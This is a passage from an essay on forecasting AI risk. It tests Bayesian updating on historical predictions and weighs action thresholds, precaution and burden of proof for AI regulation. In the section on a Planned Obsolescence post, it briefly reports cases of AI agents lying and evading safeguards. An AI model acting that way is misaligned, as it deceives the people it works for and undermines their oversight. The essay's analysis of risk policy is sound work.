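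The same experts' estimate for 2100 is five times higher if progress up to 2030 is rapid, so someone who accepts their figures should revise her forecast far more after seeing what AI can do in 2030 than after seeing that it hasn't yet caused a catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on developments six to 24 months ahead, because nobody can build up a record on the arrival of human-level AI itself. Forecasters who expect great changes by 2050 and those who expect continuity should both be willing to say what ought to happen by 2028 if they are right.

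We will learn more from some questions if they resolve one way than the other. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI existed. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, it will be 99 divided by 91, or about 1.1, in favour of the superforecasters. A sceptic who is right about 2030 will therefore have very little evidence against the 9% forecast, and should not treat each year without the change as a victory.

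Forecasts with early dates are easier to test. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would exist by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave this about a 6% chance. The author credited the company for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise and had included intermediate milestones. If Anthropic's forecast fails, people should trust the company's dates less, though they will have learned much less about whether powerful AI will exist by 2050.

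The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 50% chance that this will happen by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Someone who holds this view already expects many years to pass without success, so she should lower her estimate for 2050 only a little when they do.

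## The steps applied to three past claims

Old forecasts, unlike forecasts for 2050, can already be compared with what happened. We apply the steps to three famous claims: that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, that physicists would set off a nuclear chain reaction, and that machines would be able to do all human work by 1985. For each, we work out what a careful listener should have believed at the time and compare that with the outcome. The harvests, prices, dates and quotations are on record, but the likelihood ratios are illustrations, and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own.

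### Famine in the 1970s

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which sold about two million copies. Its opening lines, quoted in Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969), predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever anyone did. Ehrlich soon extended the period to "the 1970s and 1980s" in the revised edition (Ehrlich 1968). That edition also gives a minimum of ten million deaths for each year of the 1970s, so the forecast for that decade can be tested against a threshold of 100 million famine deaths.

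Ehrlich also included some fictional scenarios, such as a war in Thailand in 1972. According to Paleo-Future's *The Population Bomb* (2007), he warned that none of them would come true as stated, so it would be unfair to grade them. He gave no such warning about the number of deaths.

Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* notes that from the late 1800s until the 1960s, famines commonly killed more than ten million people in a decade. The continuity forecast for the 1970s was therefore ten million deaths, and Ehrlich predicted ten times as many.

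Past decades are the obvious reference class. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about five new famines a decade from 1870 to the middle of the 20th century and about four a decade afterwards. The count includes only famines that killed at least 100,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025). Famine deaths did not come near 100 million in any of the ten decades before 1970, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance, or 8%, that they would reach it in the next decade. A forecaster who would have given the first decade a 1 in 50 chance gets 1 in 60, or about 2%, after the same ten decades.

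Steinhardt's rates for disasters of all kinds give a similar answer. In 1968, 100 million people were nearly 3% of humanity. If a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as common, one that kills that share of people has about a 7% chance of happening in a decade. Nobody had these rates in 1968, and outsiders didn't yet know how many people had died in China's famine around 1960, but they knew enough about earlier famines to arrive at a range like 2% to 8%.

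Ehrlich's main evidence was population growth. He estimated that humanity had once taken about 1,000 years to double, then 200, then 80, and was now on course to double in 35. He calculated that 900 more years at that rate would put about 100 people on every square yard of the Earth's surface. As with Karnofsky's calculation about atoms, a limit so far away is little help in forecasting the next decade. And populations were growing quickly because fewer people were dying, which we would expect if food supplies were keeping up. A likelihood ratio of 2 in Ehrlich's favour seems generous.

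His other evidence was stronger. He wrote that food production in poor countries was falling further behind population every year, and parts of India had suffered famine in the mid-1960s. If this evidence was three times as likely in a world heading for mass starvation as in one that wasn't, the two ratios multiply to 6. That raises the range to between 11% and 34%, high enough to give a listener in 1967 good reason to worry.

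In 1966, India imported 18,000 tons of seed for short-stemmed wheat, which the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed in Mexico to make good use of water and fertiliser. The World Food Prize Foundation reports that India's wheat production rose from 12 million tons in 1965 to 17 million in 1968. That is about 12% a year, while the population was growing by a little over 2%. Good weather could explain part of a single harvest, so suppose a jump like this had a 15% chance if mass starvation was coming and a 60% chance if it wasn't. The ratio is 1/4, and the probability of mass starvation falls to between 3% and 12%.

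Ehrlich wrote as if he were certain. Even to be 90% sure, he needed evidence with a ratio of between about 100 and 440, but all of this evidence together has a ratio of 1.5. He wrote in *The Population Bomb* that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. A listener who based her starting probability on the opinions of the people Ehrlich had met would have begun much too high. Borlaug was not complacent either. In his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (Borlaug 1970), he said that more than half of the world's people were hungry.

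India's population grew from 548 million to 683 million between 1971 and 1981, and the country never ran out of food, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*. India was self-sufficient in all cereals by 1974, according to an account of Borlaug's life quoted in The Tribune's *Remembering Father of Green Revolution*. Worldwide, famine deaths fell to about one or two million a decade. But new famines broke out almost as often as before, so anyone who had predicted only that famines would continue was right.

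Ehrlich's defenders can't easily call the book a warning that people heeded in time, because he had written that the deaths would come despite any crash programme. They can defend his general claim that population can't grow for ever on a finite planet. That claim is true, but it has no date, so the food supply of the 1970s didn't test it. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Population Bomb* records that forty years later Ehrlich and his wife Anne still thought the book, "despite its flaws", offered a useful way of looking at the food crisis.

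### The bet on metal prices

People often treat a bet that Ehrlich lost as the final verdict on his views. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages, let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and bet that they would become cheaper. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) describes how the two men staked $200 on each metal and compared inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 and September 1990. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.

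The bet wasn't about food, so it hardly bears on the famine forecast. It is also weak evidence about metals. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, ran the same bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The published version adds one more period and gives almost the same result, with Ehrlich winning 61.6% of the bets, according to *Sex, Drugs and Economics* (2021). The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re-examined*, left out the war years and found that Simon would have won most of the time.

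| Analysis | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 98 ten-year periods, 1900–2007 | Ehrlich wins 61.2% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 83 twenty-five-year periods, 1900–2007 | Ehrlich wins 59.0% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, by decade since 1900 | Roughly even |
| Pooley and Tupy | 1900–2019, without war years | Julian Simon wins 69.9% |

The 98 periods are much less evidence than they seem because they overlap. For example, 1900–1910 and 1901–1911 have nine years in common, and a century contains only about ten separate decades. Wars could reasonably be left out, since they push up metal prices for reasons unrelated to how much metal is in the ground, but people who make a ten-year bet can't cancel it if a war breaks out.

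These results give a rough likelihood ratio for the bet. Prices had little long-run trend over the century and fell in about 39% of the ten-year periods. Suppose the chance of a fall would have been 20% if metals had been running out. Julian Simon's win then favours his view by a factor of about 2, which is weak evidence.

The whole century provides better evidence for his view. Our World in Data finds that these prices are not very different from those of 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. The details still depend on the starting year. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* reports that copper cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980 but less than in 1900.

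In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Julian Simon a new bet on a list of other trends, and he refused. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak conclude in *Care to Wager Again?* that for the trends they could measure, Ehrlich's side would have come out ahead in the first decade.

### The nuclear chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association on 11 September 1933 that people who hoped to get power from splitting atoms were talking moonshine. The news agency report in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) makes this sound like a verdict on atomic energy in general. In a longer newspaper version, listed in a collection of quotations under *Ernest Rutherford*, he says that we can't hope to get useful energy "in this way", and that the knowledge might be of practical value some day.

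"This way" meant firing particles at atoms with a machine. Backreaction (2011) says Rutherford was discussing the new accelerator at Cambridge, which used far more energy than it could ever release. Nearly all the protons missed the nuclei, which are positively charged and repelled the rest. He was right about that method, and he also knew that the nucleus contains a great deal of energy. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared that somebody might release it before people had learned to live in peace.

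To compare forecasts, a listener in 1933 needed an event and a date, such as a self-sustaining nuclear reaction by the end of 1943. Scientists had known since about 1903 that atoms held enormous energy, and people had hoped to use it since then. *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report from 1923, describes the hope that people would push a button instead of toiling for a living. Rutherford was already doubtful. For a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100 and 30 years of failure, Davidson's formula gives a 1% to 7% chance of success in the next ten years.

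The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of another way. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and so on. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ atoms would be reacting at once, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934, though he didn't know of any element that behaved like this.

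The idea deserved some weight because it avoided Rutherford's objection. But Szilard spent years failing to find a suitable element, which removed most of that weight. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held his patent, that there was no longer any need to keep it. By then there had been 35 years of failure and five years remained, so the formula gives between 0.5% and 3.6%.

That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing tens of millions of times as much energy as an atom does in a chemical reaction. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a discovery like this around then if a chain reaction was less than five years away, and a 2% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 25.

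According to Szilard's later account, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first thought there was only a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die. Fermi didn't attach a date to his figure, but it was reasonable. Starting at about 0.4% and applying a ratio of 25 also gives 10%.

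In March 1939 teams in Paris and New York, including Fermi's and Szilard's, found that each uranium atom that split released about two neutrons or more. If that result had a 95% chance when a chain reaction was near and a 19% chance when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 5. The ratio is only 5 because ordinary uranium absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and Niels Bohr had already argued that only a rare form of uranium, less than 1% of the metal, splits easily.

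| When | Illustrative ratio | From the low start | From the high start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 1938 | | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| After the discovery of fission | 25 | 11% | 48% |
| After the neutron measurements | 5 | 38% | 82% |

The odds rose 125-fold in about four months on evidence from a few laboratories. That evidence was strong because other laboratories repeated the work within days of hearing about fission. In 1989, by contrast, two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of water at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and the claim soon lost most of its support.

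Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. It produced about half a watt. Someone who had predicted useful electricity by 1943 would have been wrong, since no reactor generated any until 1951.

### Machines that can do any work

Herbert Simon was a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and was not related to the Simon who bet against Ehrlich. In *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* therefore lists the prediction as having failed in 1985. *This week in The History of AI* credits the sentence to his 1960 book, *The New Science of Management Decision*, which would put the deadline at 1980.

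Herbert Simon had been saying similar things for years. In a 1957 speech, he and his colleague Allen Newell said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes them as expecting such machines to handle every kind of problem that people do in the "visible future". According to the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*, they also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years after the speech.

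The starting probability can come from Davidson's method again. By the end of 1965, the field had failed for nine years, and Herbert Simon's forecast had 20 years left to run. First-trial probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/100 give a 2% and a 16% chance of success in those 20 years. Even Laplace's rule gives only 67%. To be 90% sure, Simon needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 450 if he started from 2%, or about 50 if he started from 16%. Davidson chose those first-trial probabilities in 2021, so a listener in 1965 would have had to guess her own, perhaps from how long flight or the steam engine had taken.

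Some evidence supported him. Programs had proved theorems in logic, solved calculus problems from student exams and won a game of draughts against a strong player. But critics explained why these successes might not mean much. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus observed that work on games, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had each begun with quick successes and then slowed. He argued that people solve problems differently from those programs. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks weak before she calculates any moves, while a program had to search through the possibilities.

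The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, gave a simple example in 1960. To translate "The box was in the pen", a program has to know that the pen is a child's playpen, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. People know countless facts like this, and nobody knew how to give them all to a machine.

If Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel were right, early successes on tidy problems were likely whether or not machines would soon be able to do everything. Suppose the successes had a 90% chance if Herbert Simon was right and a 45% chance if he wasn't, a ratio of 2. The slow progress in chess and translation had perhaps a 20% chance if he was right and an 80% chance if he wasn't, a ratio of 1/4. Multiplied together, the two ratios halve the odds that Simon was right, leaving a probability between 1% and 8%.

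Herbert Simon also made a modest economic forecast. He expected the average American family's income to reach $28,000, in the money of the time, soon after 2000. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) describes how the economist Robert Heilbroner mocked this forecast in a review. Heilbroner pointed out that at 3% growth a year, families would earn $224,000 a century later, and he thought people would run out of things to want long before then. Simon (1966) replied that the world's economic problems were problems of scarcity, and he dismissed the "bogeyman of automation".

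He predicted machines that could do all human work by 1985, but an average income that would only double between 1986 and 2006. These predictions are hard to reconcile with Davidson's argument that such machines might cause explosive growth, unless the forecaster thought firms would be very slow to use them. Both predictions were too optimistic, although the one about income only extended a trend. The $28,000 he forecast for 2006 is worth about $174,000 in that year's prices, more than twice what the average American family earned.

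The failure of Herbert Simon's prediction in 1985, like the years of failure in Davidson's model, counted mainly against people who had been confident of early success. It counted much less against the general claim that machines will one day do all human work. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of success within 20 years fell only from 16% in 1965 to 14% in 1985. With 1/1,000, it stayed at about 2%. By the formula for forecasters with bad records, Simon's next prediction might have deserved no weight, but ignoring it wouldn't have pushed the probability below its starting point. Muehlhauser's history of AI predictions places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, so Simon's prediction is also a poor guide to what researchers said in other decades.

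The failure also counted against his method, which was to write down rules for a program to follow. Dreyfus thought real progress would need a different kind of computer, more like the brain. Most of today's leading AI systems learn from examples, using networks loosely modelled on brain cells, but they run on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus was right that the programs of 1965 were not on their way to doing all human work, but he seems to have underestimated what digital computers could do, and he lost a game of chess to one in 1967.

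### Choosing cases whose outcomes are known

All three claims looked improbable at the start, and their starting ranges overlap, so only the specific evidence distinguished them. A listener who dismissed every improbable claim would have been right about the famine and the machines but wrong about the chain reaction.

| Claim | Starting range | Combined ratio | After the evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
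| 100 million famine deaths in the 1970s | 2–8% | 1.5 | 3–12% | Didn't happen |
| Chain reaction by the end of 1943 | 0.5–3.6% | 125 | 38–82% | Happened in 1942 |
| Machines able to do all human work by 1985 | 2–16% | 0.5 | 1–8% | Didn't happen |

The table makes the procedure look better than it is, because anyone who chooses likelihood ratios for these cases today knows how they ended. A reader in the summer of 1968 might have given population growth and the food shortages a ratio of 5 each, and attributed the Indian harvest to good weather. She would have followed every step correctly and reached a combined ratio of 25, which puts the probability of mass famine between 34% and 68%. One safeguard is to have someone who doesn't know the outcome choose the ratios, but this is hardly possible for claims that aren't obscure, like these.

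Hindsight also affects when the calculation stops. The procedure seems to succeed on the chain reaction because the last evidence in the table is from March 1939. In 1936 a careful listener would have given the chain reaction a few per cent at most, and Szilard, though he was right, would have had little evidence to show her. Her estimate would still have been reasonable, since most ideas with so little support come to nothing.

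These three cases are a biased sample. People remember Ehrlich and Herbert Simon because they were so confident and so wrong, and they remember Rutherford because Szilard proved the headline wrong. Their success rate of one in three therefore can't show how often dramatic forecasts come true. The sample also leaves out awkward combinations, such as a claim that failed despite excellent evidence. To find those, someone could take every prediction with a date that one newspaper printed in 1965 and write down a probability for each before looking up what happened.

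## Deciding who must act before the question is settled

The British Admiralty had good reason to keep Szilard's chain-reaction patent secret even if it doubted the reaction would work. Secrecy had almost no downside, and publishing the patent might have helped an enemy if Szilard was right. A claim can fall far short of its evidential burden and still be a good reason to act, and a short calculation shows how probable the claim must be to justify acting.

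### The action threshold

Suppose a danger would cause a loss L, and a precaution costing C would remove a fraction r of that loss. If the danger has probability p, the precaution saves p × r × L on average. It is worth taking when this is more than C, which means when

p > C/(rL)

If the precaution costs 1, the loss would be 1,000 and the precaution removes half of it, the threshold is 1/500, or 0.2%.

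Most precautions taken near this threshold will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose 500 separate dangers each have a 1% chance of being real, and someone takes a precaution against every one. At 1 per precaution, she spends 500. Five of the dangers prove real, and she avoids a loss of 500 on each, or 2,500 in total. A critic could truthfully report that 99% of her alarms were false, but she is still 2,000 ahead.

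Leaving things out of C is an easy way to abuse the calculation. A precaution may delay something useful, or bring dangers of its own. False alarms also make people slower to respond to the next warning. The table adds each of these to the example, using invented figures.

| What the cost includes | Total cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The precaution itself | 1 | 0.2% |
| Plus 4 for the trust lost in a false alarm | 5 | 1% |
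| Plus 20 for the benefits people go without | 25 | 5% |
| Plus a 1% chance that the precaution itself causes a loss of 1,000 | 35 | 7% |

The threshold has risen 35-fold, although nobody has learned anything about the danger. Two people who both put the danger at 2% can therefore disagree about what to do because only one of them counts the forgone benefits.

### Kaplow on the standard of proof

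Courts and regulators also have to act before they are certain. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) asks how strong their evidence should be if the aim is to make society better off. He finds that lawyers have given surprisingly little justification for the usual standards. They defend the 50% standard in civil cases mainly by saying they see no reason to prefer one kind of mistake to the other, and the stricter standard in criminal cases by pointing to the high stakes. But high stakes also make it worse to acquit the guilty, and multiplying the harm from both mistakes by the same number doesn't change which is worse.

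Kaplow compares this with medicine. Doctors reserve a dangerous cancer treatment for patients who almost certainly need it, but may recommend a cheap, harmless vitamin to people with only a small chance of benefiting. Nobody thinks doctors should operate whenever a disease is more than 50% likely.

He thinks the comparison is close when the law controls future conduct, as it does when officials license drivers or nuclear power plants. Suppose an activity is worth b to the applicant and would do harm H if the applicant is dangerous. Refusing a dangerous applicant gains H − b, while refusing a safe one loses b. If the applicant is dangerous with probability p, the two sides balance when

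p(H − b) = (1 − p)b

which simplifies to p = b/H. This is the action threshold again, for a ban that costs b and removes the whole loss.

| Harm compared with benefit | Refuse when the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 91% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 20 times | 5% |
| 500 times | 0.2% |

The 50% standard is right only when the harm is twice the benefit. Kaplow gives the example that an examiner should be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence.

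A low threshold also reduces the evidence a forecaster needs. If a danger starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000, she needs a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to raise that to 50%, but only 20 to raise it to 0.2%. The starting probability still matters, and Kaplow warns that regulators who feel uneasy about using base rates will make worse decisions.

His analysis also gives two reasons for caution about low thresholds. First, the prospect of refusal can discourage people from starting useful work, such as research on a new drug, and the loss goes unnoticed because the drug is never developed. Second, he argues that a very demanding standard may be best for prosecutions where a government could use its powers against political opponents.

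### The precautionary principle

In January 1998, scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a well-known version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, people should take precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect. The principle also places the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity, rather than on the public.

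The first part follows from the action threshold whenever the possible harm is large and the precaution is a small burden. But the Wingspread statement doesn't specify how probable the harm must be or how great a burden the precaution may be. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, because precautions have risks too. A country that refuses to build nuclear power stations may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. If anyone who proposes a risky course must first prove it safe, the country can neither build the stations nor refuse to build them.

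Defenders can answer that the principle is meant for cases where the harms differ in kind. A country can build a power station ten years late, but it can't bring back an extinct species. Defenders can also say that the company selling a product usually knows more about it than the people it might hurt. These are good reasons to ask the company for more evidence, but they still have to appear in the calculation, as a larger L or a better way of estimating p.

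### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The threshold falls towards zero as the possible loss grows. If the precaution costs 1 and would halve a loss of 10¹⁵, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above two in a quadrillion, and nobody can tell a probability that small from one a thousand times smaller.

In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a much larger reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks the mugger is extremely unlikely to keep his word. But whatever probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it, so someone who always maximises expected value has to pay.

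One response is that the probability of a promise being kept should fall as the promised reward grows. A stranger who promises ten pounds might pay, but one who promises a quadrillion pounds almost certainly can't. If the probability falls faster than the reward rises, a bigger promise makes the offer worse. This works for money, but it is harder to show for every kind of promise. Another response is to limit how much any outcome can count, but then somebody has to choose the limit.

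A speculative danger can also usually be matched by an equally speculative one that supports the opposite policy. In a discussion of GPT-4 on Astral Codex Ten, one reader mocked the fear of superintelligent AI by suggesting that alien warships might be on their way to demolish the Earth and that developing AI quickly might be our only hope. If the only evidence for either danger is that nobody can rule it out, the two dangers together give no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

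The joke works only against dangers with no evidence behind them, and a probability of 1% isn't tiny in the sense that troubled Pascal. Suppose a policy does as much harm as a million deaths but reduces the risk that all eight billion people will die by a tenth. If we count only people alive today, the policy is worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 0.13%. Someone who rejects it has to argue that the risk is lower, or that the policy does more harm or reduces the risk by less.

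### Narayanan and Kapoor against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, argued in 2024 that nobody has an estimate good enough for such a calculation. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the liberal democratic principle that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the release of open AI models, for example, would hurt the people and companies who benefit from them. They are entitled to an explanation, and a probability estimate with no method behind it doesn't explain the restriction.

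The essay considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class is close enough to extinction from AI. The second is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency changes with size, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nothing comparable exists for AI. The third is to use the forecaster's own judgement, but forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

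According to the essay, a good record on other questions can't settle who is right, because it hardly shows whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about 100 million questions under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

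These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough under either score. That is still a lot, so testing forecasters on small probabilities is difficult but possible. Skill at predicting these rare events might not carry over to AI, however.

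Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will be immensely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also penalizes low estimates so heavily that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report one near the top. This point about scoring is a weaker objection to using the estimates in policy. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report the average, about 5%, and the average is also the figure to compare with the threshold for action.

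In a note, they conclude that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". People who want governments to restrict freedom because of a high estimate have to justify that estimate, and nobody is currently using low estimates to justify restrictions. They still want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they accept forecasts of nearer and more measurable events, such as AI's effects on jobs.

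### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A reader of the essay on the blog then called AI Snake Oil replied that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader agreed that policies should make sense if the risk is low, but thought they should also make sense if it is high.

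The spread of estimates matters less for some decisions than for others. If a measure's threshold is 0.2%, the median estimate from either group in the tournament is high enough to justify it, and so is even the estimate of an expert at the 25th percentile. If the threshold is 5%, the estimates of the typical superforecaster and most of the experts are too low. Governments can therefore use very rough probabilities to choose cheap precautions, but they need defensible estimates for an expensive ban. This supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend without discarding the estimates.

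Numbers also help expose confusion about what counts as a small risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI ending in doom at only 15%. AI as Normal Technology treats her remark as a sign that people can't interpret such figures. But without the figure, nobody would have noticed that she was calling herself an optimist about a risk 75 times the 0.2% threshold.

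Another reader of the essay raised a problem with r. A policymaker has to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, and an overall probability of doom doesn't tell her that. She can ask what would happen if people did nothing about an asteroid, but there is no clear equivalent for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. This is a serious difficulty for every side, since someone who expects a restriction to do more harm than good also needs to estimate its effects.

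A 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the risks of advanced AI, defends Narayanan and Kapoor's standards while disagreeing with them about the danger. It compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Such rules make science slow to reach agreement. Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. But the rules let people with very different starting probabilities agree on the strongest evidence. The post's author expects that governments that relaxed them would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

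The author nevertheless thinks these rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it. When researchers tried to repeat an experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers, some participants dropped out because they didn't want to risk having to work without the tools. The proposed remedy is to build a scientific consensus much faster than usual, using the many cases in which AI agents have already lied or evaded safeguards. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would have one of the field's main conferences lead that effort.

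This seems better than asking governments to trust whichever forecaster sounds most convincing. But it depends on the evidence arriving before the harm, and Arrhenius's example shows how long the evidence can take.

### Whether deep uncertainty favours going ahead

Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander disagreed about this in March 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where a technology this important will lead, just as nobody could have foreseen the effects of the printing press. He wrote that extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other particular future. He favoured going ahead, partly because other countries, especially China, would develop AI anyway.

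Scott Alexander accused Tyler Cowen of reasoning that because we can't predict the future, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a vast alien starship approaching Earth, Alexander argued, nobody could predict what its crew would do, but few people would find that reassuring. He thought people who are very uncertain should assign a moderate probability to disaster.

Alexander is right that many improbable stories can add up to a likely outcome, but his argument doesn't show what their total probability is. A person who knows nothing can get a different probability by dividing up the possibilities differently, so a "moderate" probability needs the same kinds of evidence as any other starting probability.

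Cowen's best argument is that r may be small. If other countries would build the same systems a year later, a national ban might remove only 2% of the expected loss instead of 50%, which would raise the threshold in the first example from 0.2% to 5%. He can also argue that a restriction would give up very large benefits from AI. Both arguments are claims about what a restriction would do, and uncertainty alone doesn't support either.

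Another reader on Astral Codex Ten called this kind of dispute "null hypothesis football". One side assumes AI poses zero risk until somebody proves otherwise, and the other assumes it is dangerous until somebody proves it safe.

### Showing harm or showing safety

Governments can let developers proceed unless regulators show that a system is harmful, or they can require developers to show that it is safe first. The choice of default would hardly matter if everyone had the same evidence and used a single threshold, and Kaplow treats the default as relevant only for breaking ties. It matters in practice because evidence is often missing and one side may be better placed to obtain it.

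The first argument for making regulators show harm is that people should be free to act without permission, since most of what they want to do is harmless. It is also much harder to show that a general-purpose system is safe in every use than to show that it is dangerous in one. A large company can pay for hundreds of pages of documentation that a university group or a small competitor can't afford. And officials with the power to withhold permission may use it to favour friends or punish critics.

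The opposing argument is that the developer should carry the burden because it has the system, the test results and the staff who understand them. If regulators must prove harm, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Requiring the developer to show safety forces it to look, though it will also be tempted to report only the favourable tests. The argument is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, because regulators can't wait for victims and then correct the rule.

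An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose developers propose 1,000 training runs, of which ten would be dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped, out of 10 | Safe runs stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators must show harm | 4 | 10 |
| Developers must show safety | 9 | 260 |

The second rule stops five more dangerous runs and 250 more safe ones, or 50 safe runs for each dangerous one. If every run has the same value to its developer, stopping each additional dangerous run means losing the value of 51 runs, including its own. The second rule is therefore better if a dangerous run would cause more than 51 times as much harm as a run is worth. That is unlikely for a faulty shopping assistant, but it could easily be true for a system that might help someone make a biological weapon.

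One can support "evidence-based" AI policy without accepting the first rule. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that policymakers need evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads them to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that industries used the same language to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. They want the first AI regulations to help people find and study risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so. Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, similarly argued that year in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that policy should help to produce evidence as well as respond to it.

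The tobacco comparison comes from cases in which the danger was real, so it can't show how often such demands for evidence are justified. But the proposal to seek evidence first doesn't depend on it. The precaution discussed earlier costs 1 and saves 500 if the danger is real. If the chance of that is 1%, acting now gains 4 on average. Waiting for a test that settles the question gains about 5, because people then pay for the precaution only if they need it. If the delay means that the precaution can remove only 30% of the loss instead of 50%, waiting gains about 3, so it is better to act now. It is also better to act now if nobody is running the test, because waiting then gains nothing.

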